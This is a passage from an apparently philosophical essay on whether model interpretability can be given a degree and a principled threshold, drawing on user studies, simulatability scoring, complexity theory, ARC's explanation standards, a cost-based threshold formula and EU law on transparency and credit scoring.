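The two measures rank the models in the same order, although the difference between the regression and the network on the first task was not statistically significant. The what-if question is the better test of functional interpretability because it is close to Räz's first test of grasp, whereas someone can fill in a worksheet correctly with no idea what the network does.

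Slack and colleagues also turned these scores into a yes-or-no property. They call a model locally interpretable if people do significantly better than chance on both tasks. The tree and the regression passed. The network failed because 54 percent was not significantly above 50 after the researchers corrected for running many statistical tests. But if 2,000 people had taken part and the same share had answered correctly, the network would have passed too. A significance test is a reasonable way to check for any understanding at all, but it makes a poor threshold for interpretability because the result depends on how many people take part.

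The researchers had hoped to replace experiments with a number that anyone could compute from a model, the number of operations it performs on an input. In one of their trees, an answer five levels down takes 17 operations and an answer ten levels down takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, in some cases over half an hour for a network, but accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations. But nobody saw a tree or a regression of that size, so the cause could be the number of operations or something else about networks.

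The count differs from one input to the next, so even if it worked perfectly, it would not give a single degree for a whole tree. We would still have to decide whether to use the average, the worst case or something else.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Some differences show up in people's speed but not in their accuracy. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments with sets of rules. The rules were about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. People had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether changing an observation would change the answer. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules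 introduced. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, sometimes under its own name.

Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer. Each extra line added about one second, though this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings, food and medicine. Repeating conditions had no clear effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept where it was needed instead of defining it separately and referring to it by name. This is a little surprising, because programmers usually consider named parts easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

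None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the effects showed up in response time instead. If we took accuracy as the degree of interpretability, we would have no evidence that a set of rules with five new concepts is less interpretable than a set with one. If we took response time, the two sets would differ by more than 20 seconds per question. People's ratings of difficulty mostly followed response time, but this may be partly because slower work meant lower hourly pay.

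The results also help somewhat with exchange rates. For these rules, one new concept adds about as much time as six extra lines. A weighted score needs this kind of number, and this one comes from people's performance rather than an analyst's choice. But it holds only for time, for rules of this kind, and for people who had already passed a set of practice questions.

### Better predictions and worse error-spotting

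The sharpest conflict between measures comes from experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 3,800 people in total. The researchers used linear formulas that predict New York City apartment prices. One formula had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other had eight. Some people saw the formula's weights, while others saw only its inputs and predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behavior had to come from how they presented the model.

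In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at ten practice apartments and then twelve new ones. About a fifth worked without a model. The rest guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, people who saw the two-input formula with its weights predicted the model best. People who saw the eight-input formula with its weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, but it also held in the second experiment. The worst group's average error was $129,000 larger than the best group's, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average.

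This complicates the earlier point about access. People without the weights could still learn from the practice examples, and that worked better for them than reading eight weights did for the people who saw them.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued the apartment at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't, although the researchers had expected them to notice that it was too high. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

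In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights did no worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that people's own guesses about the model had pulled their estimates toward its price. A fourth experiment left out these guesses, and people who saw the weights again did worse at correcting the model. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, so a one-line warning can change how models rank on this measure.

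The formula with visible weights is arguably more interpretable for prediction and less interpretable for spotting mistakes. For functional interpretability, we can reasonably give priority to prediction, because spotting a mistake also requires knowing what apartments are worth, and so measures understanding *with* a model more than understanding *of* it. A hospital may care more about catching mistakes, though. If it wants one degree that covers prediction, error-spotting and speed, it has to weigh them against each other, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

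### Newer experiments

Three experiments from 2026 add to this picture, although none of them repeats the earlier tests of model size.

The first, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), compares linear formulas with decision trees as explanations of small neural networks trained to classify wines and mushrooms. In a study with 340 people, the formula helped more for the wines, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more for the mushrooms, where they didn't. The clear advantage that Slack and colleagues found for trees therefore evidently doesn't carry over to every dataset. People also found the tree harder to use from memory than when they could see it, but this was not true of the formula. They were worse at finding a change that would alter the output than at predicting the output, which fits the idea that intervening is more demanding than predicting.

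Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the explanation and kept everything else the same. They showed 200 people a series of curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether each had a peak or a dip at one particular place. A heatmap highlighted that place, but for some people it was partly in the wrong position. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more. They got 69.0 percent right on average with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5 percent with heatmaps that were 85 percent correct, 54.4 percent with those that were 70 percent correct, and 52.5 percent with those that were 55 percent correct.

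Some people predicted well but could not state the rule. Of the 23 people who got at least 80 percent right with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 could name the pattern that the AI used, nine described a wrong pattern, and two found none. Self-assessment was even less reliable. The group with the least accurate heatmaps predicted barely better than guessing, yet 37 percent of them said they understood how the AI worked.

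In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. The concept behind the algorithm must be familiar, the concept must be a single idea rather than a mixture, and the algorithm must apply it much as the person would. In their experiment, 1,250 people saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher. Accuracy was highest when an algorithm met all three conditions and close to random when it failed any of them. Some predictable algorithms used large language models, while some simple ones that only counted words were unpredictable.

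A degree based on prediction can reverse the order that Räz's four dimensions suggest. Large language models do about as badly as possible on those dimensions, but if a model ranks posts by how political they are, people can predict its rankings by judging the posts themselves. In one sense they know what the algorithm does, which is all that functional interpretability requires. They are relying on their own concept of "political", though, and will be wrong wherever the model departs from it. How often that happens in a test depends on which posts the experimenter picks, so a prediction score needs a rule for choosing the test cases, much as a weighted score needs a rule for choosing the weights.

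### Gradual decline or a break?

The older experiments mostly suggest a gradual decline in speed and, for trees, in accuracy. But Lage and colleagues tested only a few lengths and fitted straight lines, which can't reveal a sudden change. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared only two sizes, so their data can't show what happens in between.

Baer and colleagues place a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent correctness, because people's accuracy fell as the heatmaps became less correct but hardly changed between 70 and 55 percent. I don't find this convincing evidence of a break. At 70 percent correctness, people were already close to the 50 percent they would get by guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Above that level, accuracy fell by 6.6 points in one step and 8.1 in the next, which looks fairly even. The distribution of scores is better evidence, because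 nobody in the two groups with the least correct heatmaps got more than 75 percent right, whereas many people with fully correct heatmaps did. But the experiment varied the quality of an explanation, and gradually increasing the size of a model might affect people differently.

Popowski and colleagues compared algorithms that met a condition with algorithms that didn't. The near-random scores they found also look like a break, but this comparison doesn't show what happens as an algorithm gradually departs from a person's concept. Whether a real break would justify a particular threshold is a separate question.

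### Language models as test subjects

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and large language models have far too many parts to test this way, so researchers use other language models in place of people. They often test features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that seem to respond to something specific, such as text about rent.

A language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of rent". A second language model, the simulator, uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The score is how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity, so it measures simulatability with a language model, rather than a person, as the test subject.

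Suppose the simulator sorts 100 passages into active and inactive and gets 80 right, for a score of 0.8. If we call a feature interpretable at 0.7 or above, this one qualifies. But if the inactive passages were all about cooking and we replace them with passages about mortgages, the simulator may get only 65 right. The feature would then no longer qualify, although neither it nor its description has changed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring procedure. A cutoff of 0.7 therefore means little unless everyone uses the same procedure.

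The score also depends on the simulator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations that language models give of their own behavior. A simulator tries to predict, with and without the explanation, how the model would respond to altered prompts. The researchers trained models to explain themselves better and tested the explanations on five simulators of different strengths. The explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones worse at predicting. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that simulators can also bypass an explanation. A simulator that can work out the answer for itself will score well however bad the explanation is.

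Even a reliable automated score would measure only how well a language model understands something. To use the score as a degree of interpretability, we would need evidence that the descriptions that help the model also help people.

### Whose understanding?

All these results support the claim in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that a model has a degree of interpretability only relative to a person and a task. The paper goes further and calls interpretability subjective. It argues that two judges could have completely different ideas of how a model works, and that a judgment of interpretability is an opinion that nobody can simply adopt from someone else.

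The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Whether a landlord correctly predicts 18 of 20 rents is a fact that other people can check. Similarly, a child can be tall for a six-year-old and short for a ten-year-old, and both are facts. So instead of D(M) we could write D(M, P, T), where P is a group of people and T is a task. The hospital could let P be its own doctors and T be the questions they must answer about patients. The degree would then be objective, but another hospital with different doctors might get a different one for the same model.

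A group's overall result can also hide large differences between its members. Of the 900 people whom Lage and colleagues recruited, only 367 remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. Excluding them was sensible, since many were probably rushing to get paid, but the results come from people who could already use such rules. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the average for fully correct heatmaps combined the 23 people who predicted well with 28 others, many of whom scored close to chance.

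The way we summarize a group's scores can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose everyone who uses model A predicts 15 of 20 outputs correctly, while half the people who use model B get 19 right and the other half get 10. The averages are 75 percent for A and 72.5 percent for B. Only A is interpretable if the hospital requires an average of 75 percent, but only B is if it requires at least half of its doctors to reach 80 percent.

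## How could a threshold be set on principle?

Suppose the hospital measures interpretability by the share of what-if questions about a model that its own doctors answer correctly. It still has to choose the threshold d. If it picks 0.8, the maker of a model that scores 0.79 will want to know why, and the hospital will need a better reason than having to draw the line somewhere.

Some cutoffs have better reasons than others. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, a glass is full when nothing more fits, an elevator's weight limit depends on what the cable has to hold, and the law sets the voting age. Each example suggests a way to choose d.

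### A break in the facts

Water heats gradually, but at 100 degrees Celsius it turns to steam. If interpretability changed as abruptly at some point, that point would be an obvious place for a threshold. Experiments on people haven't found a clear change of this kind, but there are mathematical candidates.

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies when a decision tree built from a fixed list of simple checks can imitate a more complicated classifier, such as a neural network. The tree's depth is the largest number of checks on any branch, and its error is the share of cases in which it disagrees with the classifier. The smallest depth that achieves a given error works as a degree of interpretability, since people can follow a shallow tree more easily than a deep one.

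Their main example is a disk. Suppose a model labels an apartment "central" if it is within five kilometers of the city center, so that the central area is a disk on the map. How well a tree can imitate this model depends on the checks it may use and on where the apartments are:

- If the tree can check only how far east an apartment is, it can't imitate the model. An apartment at the center and one ten kilometers due north have the same east-west position, so the tree must give them the same label. If half of all apartments are at each spot, it gets half of them wrong.
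- If the tree can check which side of any straight line an apartment is on, it can become as accurate as we like. But there is no general limit on its depth. The more the apartments crowd around the edge of the disk, the more closely the lines have to follow the circle.
- If there are also no apartments between five and six kilometers out, six lines are enough. A regular hexagon fits into the gap, with all the central apartments inside it and all the others outside. Six checks then give a perfect imitation, wherever the remaining apartments are.

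Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three possibilities, provided the simple checks aren't too flexible (formally, they have finite VC dimension). Either imitation is impossible, or it is possible without a general limit on the trees' depth, or a single constant limits the depth for every distribution of cases and every level of accuracy. If any formula limits the depth in terms of the accuracy, some constant does too. So there are no classifiers in between, for which a general limit exists but has to rise as we demand more accuracy.

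The proof depends on a modest test. A classifier passes if there is some depth, say three, at which a tree can agree with it in at least 60 percent of cases, however the cases are distributed. If it passes, there is a mixture of such trees in which at least 60 percent agree with the classifier on each case. A majority vote among a fixed number of trees from the mixture then agrees with it too. If 101 trees are enough, we can combine them by attaching the second tree to every leaf of the first, the third to every leaf of the second, and so on. The combined tree has a depth of at most 303, even if we demand a smaller error.

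If the classifier fails the test, for every depth there is a distribution of cases on which all trees of that depth do badly. For any proposed limit on depth, we can mix these distributions into one for which the limit is too low.

Depth is a matter of degree, but whether it has a finite limit is a yes-or-no question, so a graded quantity can define a sharp class. Bressan and colleagues prove a similar three-way division for many other measures of complexity, including circuit size.

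The weakness is that the limit can be any finite number. If the gap around the disk shrinks from a kilometer to 100 meters, the polygon needs 16 sides, and at ten meters it needs 50. These cases all fall in the same class, and so would a classifier that needs a million checks. People still have to choose what Bressan and colleagues describe as the maximum depth that "one is willing to call interpretable".

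The boundary doesn't distinguish between many real models. For example, a decision tree of depth 10,000 can exactly reproduce any network that classifies black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, by checking the pixels one by one. Every such network is therefore in the most interpretable class, even though the tree could have more leaves than there are atoms in the universe.

The class also depends on the list of checks. If the tree can check directly whether an apartment is within five kilometers of the center, it needs only one check. We can learn something about people from the boundary only if the list contains checks that people understand, and the theorem doesn't supply that list.

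### Questions that a computer can answer quickly

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* compares classes of models in a way that suggests another possible boundary. Its questions about a model's outputs are easiest to see with a small linear model. Suppose the model gives an apartment three points for a balcony, two for an elevator, two for a garden and one for a garage, and classifies it as expensive if it has at least four points. An apartment with all four features has eight points.

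- **Smallest change:** how few features have to change before the answer changes? Removing the balcony and the elevator leaves three points, so the answer is two.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** how few features guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? The balcony and the elevator give five points by themselves, so the answer is again two.
- **Checking a reason:** do the balcony and the garage guarantee the answer? They do, with exactly four points.
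- **Counting:** how many of the 16 possible apartments are expensive? Nine are.

With a hundred features, we can still find the smallest change easily by ranking the features by their points and removing them from the top. Counting is much harder, because there are more than 10³⁰ possible apartments and no known shortcut gives an exact count for every choice of points.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They believe, but haven't proved, that problems complete for the classes NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P can't be solved in polynomial time. The paper establishes which of these categories each question falls into for three types of models.

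| Question | Free binary decision diagrams (which include decision trees) | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

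The paper uses these results only to compare classes, but they suggest a threshold. We could call a class of models interpretable if and only if a computer can answer the questions in polynomial time. Computer scientists have relied on this boundary for decades and didn't invent it to favor any kind of model. For finding the smallest change, it also separates trees and linear models from neural networks, as most people would.

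For the other questions, the threshold doesn't always fall in the same place. Trees fail the polynomial-time requirement on finding the smallest sufficient reason, and linear models fail it on counting. If we require polynomial time for all four questions, none of the three classes is interpretable. The paper acknowledges that its comparisons depend on the chosen questions and leaves a more general approach to future research.

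The boundary also moves if we accept approximate answers. For linear models, a computer can efficiently estimate the count to within a small percentage, so they pass an approximate version of the counting test. Neural networks still fail it, under standard assumptions. We therefore have to decide how exact an answer must be before we can use the boundary to classify linear models.

The questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so the usual classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using a more detailed classification, and with some further assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights, the paper proves that the smallest change is easier to find in networks with six layers than in networks with 36. This is a difference in degree, but it doesn't establish whether six layers are few enough for a network to count as interpretable, or how six compare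 with seven.

A later paper, *Hard to Explain* (2024), studies the same three classes, but its explanations only have to hold for inputs like those in the data. An explanation for a rent model might then ignore impossible apartments, such as one on the tenth floor of a two-story building. This is closer to what people want to know, but the difficulty of a question then depends on the data as well as the model.

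The hospital can't use any of this to decide whether to accept a particular tree. Polynomial time describes how the work grows as models get larger, and one tree has only one size. A tree with four leaves and a tree with four thousand irregular leaves belong to the same class, so the classification treats them the same. Conversely, a neural network with four yes-or-no inputs belongs to a hard class, but a landlord could list its 16 possible answers on an index card and settle all four questions from the list. A computer can also work through a million leaves in a second, which no person can do. Complexity classes describe what a computer can find out about a kind of model, so at best they indicate which kinds of models a computer could help people understand.

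### Tall or full?

A threshold at the end of a scale doesn't require anyone to pick a number. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* classifies gradable words by whether their scale is open or closed, and by whether their standard is absolute or depends on context. "Tall" has an open scale because there is no greatest possible height. Its standard depends on context, since a tall child may be shorter than a short basketball player. "Full" has a closed scale, and its absolute standard is the upper end. "Bent" has an absolute standard at the lower end, because a rod with any bend at all is bent.

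We can tell these words apart by what follows from a comparison. If one glass is fuller than another, the second isn't full. If one rod is more bent than another, the first is bent. But if Ann is taller than Ben, it doesn't follow that Ann is tall or that Ben isn't.

We can know that one model is more interpretable than another without knowing whether either is interpretable, just as we can know that one person is taller than another without knowing whether either is tall. The rent tree may be interpretable even though the rent formula is more so, and one large photo network may be slightly more interpretable than another without being interpretable.

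There is some evidence on the other side. "Completely tall" sounds odd but "completely interpretable" sounds fine, which suggests that the scale of interpretability has an upper end. Räz puts constant functions at that end. It's also disputed how strictly people use words like "flat". On one view, a table with tiny bumps isn't flat, and we are speaking loosely when we call it flat. Perhaps we are also speaking loosely when we call the rent formula interpretable.

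Setting the threshold for "interpretable" at the upper end of the scale would give a useless definition that covers only constant functions. The lower end is no better, because if any understanding at all were enough, a photo network would count as interpretable when someone knew only that it labels most pictures of snow as "winter". So the everyday word seems to have a standard that depends on context, even if its scale has ends.

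An explication can still set the threshold at one end of a scale, as Barbiero and colleagues do by requiring zero violations of their three premises. But it is hard to find a scale that still relates to understanding and whose upper end real models can reach.

### When nothing is left to explain

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously, has developed two standards meant to define when an explanation of a neural network is complete.

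ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024, measures how surprising a network's behavior remains once we have an explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. An explanation adds surprise of its own if it relies on many details that just happen to work out.

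The worked example is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

We might then notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. Each "true" now adds only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits. Next, we might notice a pattern in the NOT gates. Describing it adds another 15 bits but makes each "true" only slightly more likely, so the total hardly changes.

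Finally, wherever the top half of the circuit has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noting this adds seven bits. Together, the patterns show that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of the two is always true and the final OR gate always outputs "true". The behavior is no longer surprising at all, so the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

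It makes sense to stop there because the example had no other pattern to find. ARC's researcher filled in the top half at random, copied it with every answer reversed, and joined the halves with an OR gate. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. That match is an endpoint in the sense of "full", and nobody has to choose a number for it.

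But a complete explanation in this sense may be of no use to a person. For a network that has memorized a set of facts, ARC considers a table of those facts good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network had memorized 10,000 unrelated rents, the complete explanation would just be a list of them.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* replaced this with a more concrete goal in 2025. A network's average output is usually estimated by running it on random inputs. With N inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. If a network's predicted rents have a standard deviation of 200, a sample of 100 apartments gives a typical error of 20.

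ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of parameters, that lets an algorithm estimate the average as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it reasons from the network's structure and may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. If the algorithm does worse than sampling when given an explanation, the explanation must have left out some of the structure, so matching sampling is the cutoff for a full explanation.

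Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 in 49 percent of cases, while a rough calculation predicts 50 percent. Perhaps only ten of the inputs matter and, by chance, 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. A full explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, because the algorithm can go through the 1,024 combinations itself and there is no deeper reason for the 49 percent.

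An explanation could pass just by stating the average, so ARC requires accurate estimates across a range of questions about the network, with the question picked at random. FAR.AI's summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

So far, ARC has met the standard only in simple cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. The algorithm doesn't yet work for trained networks, whose structure is what we want to understand. The standard itself is also incomplete. In a later overview, an ARC researcher admits that the organization has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

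Even if ARC succeeds, its endpoint would be on a different scale from ours. ARC says that it isn't aiming for human understanding, and that an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. In the result for random networks, for example, the algorithm needs only the weights to estimate the average, because there is no further structure to point out for that task. But a landlord who had such a network wouldn't know whether it predicts higher rents for larger apartments.

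### A purpose

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, objects to defining understanding by starting from either its minimum or its perfect form. A definition that starts from the minimum is likely to leave out things that make understanding better. One that starts from perfect understanding needs a standard of perfection that holds in every context, and he doubts there is one. He prefers to describe directly what makes understanding better or worse and let the context determine how much is enough.

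He writes about how people understand things like climate change through a theory. We can apply his account to a model by treating the model's predictor function as the thing to be understood and the landlord's idea of it ("each extra square meter adds 12") as the theory. The landlord has to accept this idea and be prepared to use it. Beyond that, the landlord understands the function better the more easily they can work with the idea, the more closely the idea fits what the model does, and the better their reasons are for accepting it.

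Philosophers call it an outright attribution when we say that someone understands something, without mentioning a degree. For Baumberger, whether such a statement is true depends on how good the understanding has to be in the context. We can set a minimum for each of the four conditions, or a minimum for acceptance and another for the other three combined, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Either way, the result is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for that context. (Whether this still amounts to an analysis of interpretability is a separate question.)

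Sometimes we can even calculate a threshold from the purpose. Suppose a bank can choose between a complicated loan model and a simple scoring table that its loan officers fully understand. The complicated model is more accurate, which earns the bank an extra $20 per application. But whenever an officer is wrong about how the model treats an applicant, the bank loses $400 on average through bad advice, complaints and uncaught errors.

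Let D be the probability that an officer is right about how the model treats an applicant. The expected loss from misunderstanding is then (1 − D) × 400 per application, and the complicated model is worth using if this is at most 20. That is the case exactly when D is at least 0.95. More generally, if B is the benefit of using the model and L is the loss from a misunderstanding, the threshold is

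d = 1 − B/L

Now suppose a film service has the same choice. Its complicated recommender earns an extra two cents per recommendation. A misunderstanding costs four cents, for example because a subscriber can't work out how to stop getting horror films and so watches less. The threshold is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so a model with a degree of 0.8 would be interpretable enough for the film service but not for the bank.

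This lets the bank explain why 0.94 isn't enough. At that level, misunderstandings would cost $24 per application, which is more than the model earns.

The calculation depends on whose losses count, though. If we replace the bank's $400 loss with the $4,000 that an unjustified refusal costs an applicant, the threshold rises to 0.995. The calculation also assumes that every misunderstanding costs the same. Officers might be right about 95 percent of applicants but wrong about nearly all the self-employed ones, whose loans are the largest, and the average wouldn't show this. Baumberger doesn't expect formulas like this one to settle such matters. He thinks that weighing the criteria and deciding when someone has met them well enough usually takes judgment.

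A more basic objection is that the threshold can change for reasons unrelated to understanding. Suppose someone improves the scoring table, so that the complicated model now earns only $10 more per application. The threshold rises to 0.975, and a model with a degree of 0.96 no longer counts as interpretable, although its officers understand it as well as before. If the benefit is greater than the loss, the threshold is below zero, and even a model that nobody understands counts as interpretable.

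We could accept this as a consequence of a contextual standard. Ann can likewise stop counting as tall when she joins a basketball team, without getting any shorter. But it seems more natural to say that the film service doesn't need an interpretable model than to say that a recommender nobody understands is interpretable. The formula provides a threshold for "interpretable enough for this use", which may be all the hospital needs but is a weaker claim than "interpretable".

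### Convention and law

In practice, the bank won't know its losses exactly. If a misunderstanding costs between $300 and $500, the threshold is between about 0.93 and 0.96. There is no reason to prefer one value within this range, but there is a good reason to fix one, because model makers and loan officers need to know what to aim for. Similarly, a fixed voting age is far more practical than testing every voter, even though people don't suddenly become able to vote sensibly on their eighteenth birthday.

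A convention of this kind can be reasonable without being uniquely correct. It is also easy to check, and nobody can adjust it to favor a particular model. But the reasons for adopting it come from the range. A rule that required 0.2 or 0.9999 would be just as clear, but there would be no reason to adopt it.

Such a number might be found in law. *Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under the current timetable, this requirement will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which includes medical devices, so it doesn't yet bind the bank or the hospital. A film recommender wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so the Act, like the cost calculation,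 sets stricter requirements where the stakes are higher.

"Sufficiently" implies a threshold, but the article doesn't give a number. It requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" and ties this to the other duties of the system's provider and deployer. The bank therefore has to work out what its staff must be able to do with a loan model before it can decide how much transparency the model needs, so the threshold again depends on a purpose. The word "type" also suggests that more of one kind of transparency may not make up for a lack of another.

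The standard concerns the output and the people who use it, and it doesn't require anyone to know everything the model does. The summary accompanying the European Commission's *Article 13* refers to deployers being able to "understand" outputs, where the law uses "interpret". The choice of word could matter, because a loan officer might correctly interpret a score of 710 as "low risk" without understanding why the model gave it.

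A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of a poor automated credit rating from the company Dun & Bradstreet. The customer relied on the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided how much information the law requires.

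According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". A commentary from a Swiss banking-law center, with the confusingly translated title *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, adds that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it may have to give that information to an authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

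This threshold is again set by a purpose rather than a number, but the purpose is fairly definite. If the company explains that two unpaid bills lowered the rating, the customer can point out that one of the bills belonged to someone else, which they couldn't do if told only that "many factors" affected it. But the threshold applies to an explanation of one decision, so even a model that is opaque as a whole could meet it.

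The two legal standards also apply to different people. A bank's trained staff may find a credit model sufficiently transparent when a rejected customer can't follow it. The reverse can also happen, if the customer gets a good explanation of one decision while the staff have to deal with thousands. Setting a single d for the credit model would mean ignoring one group or holding the bank to the stricter standard for both.

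## Is it harder to find conditions or consistent degrees?

The threshold definition builds a condition out of a degree, so it can look as if the degree has to come first. Räz concludes that conditions are the harder of the two to find. His argument takes only a few lines:

1. We can get necessary and sufficient conditions for interpretability by setting a threshold on its degree.
2. To do that, we need a consistent degree and a principled choice of threshold.
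3. A consistent degree is already hard to find, because the dimensions of interpretability are hard to combine.
4. So conditions are even harder to find than consistent degrees.

He writes only that the difficulty of finding a degree "suggests" this conclusion, and his caution is justified. The conclusion follows if the only way to find conditions is to set a threshold on a degree, because that requires finding a degree and then also choosing d. For example, with the weighted cost for MARS models, a ranking needs two numbers, the weights a and b, and a threshold definition also needs d.

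But a threshold may not be the only way to define interpretability. A whole number is even if and only if it is divisible by two, and this definition doesn't rely on degrees of evenness. If someone stated similar conditions for interpretability, we wouldn't need degrees to define it.

Räz tried to find conditions directly by looking for a mathematical property that all highly interpretable functions share. He found no adequate property, and the five proposals from philosophy and machine learning were inadequate too. These failures are good evidence that direct conditions are hard to find, but not that they are harder to find than a consistent degree, because nobody has found that either.

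Even the threshold route can work with less than a single degree. We couldn't rank the MARS models X and Y when we knew only that the weights a and b both lie between 1 and 2. With those weights, X costs between 11 and 18, Y between 12 and 16, and Z between 19 and 22. So if the hospital accepts models that cost at most 18, it accepts X and Y and rejects Z whatever the weights are. (It has to choose the limit with some luck or care. With a limit of 15, the verdicts on X and Y would depend on the weights after all.)

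### Five models, ten pairs

There is also a good argument that a consistent degree is harder to find than conditions. A yes-or-no condition only divides a set of models into two groups, while a complete ranking has to put every pair in order.

Consider the rent formula, the small rent tree, the GAM for rents, a tree with four thousand irregular leaves, and the photo network. Most people would probably call the first three interpretable and the other two not. If we assume that an interpretable model is always more interpretable than an uninterpretable one, this classification also tells us which model is more interpretable in six of the ten pairs.

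In the other four pairs, both models are on the same side of the line. Two of these pairs are easy to rank. The formula does at least as well as the GAM on all four of Räz's dimensions, and few people would rather study the photo network than the large tree. Sensible people could disagree about whether the small tree ranks above the formula, and about whether it ranks above the GAM. They would have to settle both disputes to rank all the models, but they can agree on the line without settling either.

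With 100 models, there are 100 verdicts to give but 4,950 pairs to put in order. In practice nobody would check every pair, because if one model is more interpretable than a second, and the second more than a third, we can infer that the first is more interpretable than the third. Using such inferences, seven comparisons are always enough to rank five models. But they assume that the comparisons are consistent. Counting dimensions put X, Y and Z in a circle, and anyone who inferred the last comparison instead of making it would have missed that.

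Counting pairs can be misleading, though. If we start with the four-leaf tree and split one leaf at a time until there are 4,000 irregular leaves, we get 3,997 trees and almost eight million pairs, but a single rule, that fewer leaves are better, puts them all in order. The hard part is drawing the line between interpretable and uninterpretable trees. That is why Räz uses growing trees to argue for degrees, and he is right that the condition is harder to find in this case. So it seems easier to find consistent degrees among otherwise similar models, and easier to reach yes-or-no verdicts when the models come from different families.

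Five verdicts are not enough for a definition, because the conditions also have to sort models that nobody has examined. A degree has to rank those models too, so this requirement doesn't favor either approach.

### Getting a degree from conditions

We can also start with a yes-or-no condition and get a degree from it. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) does this by comparing a model's outputs with a person's. The model is δ-interpretable by the person on a given input if their outputs differ by less than a fixed tolerance δ. The model's degree of interpretability, u, is the share of inputs on which it meets this condition.

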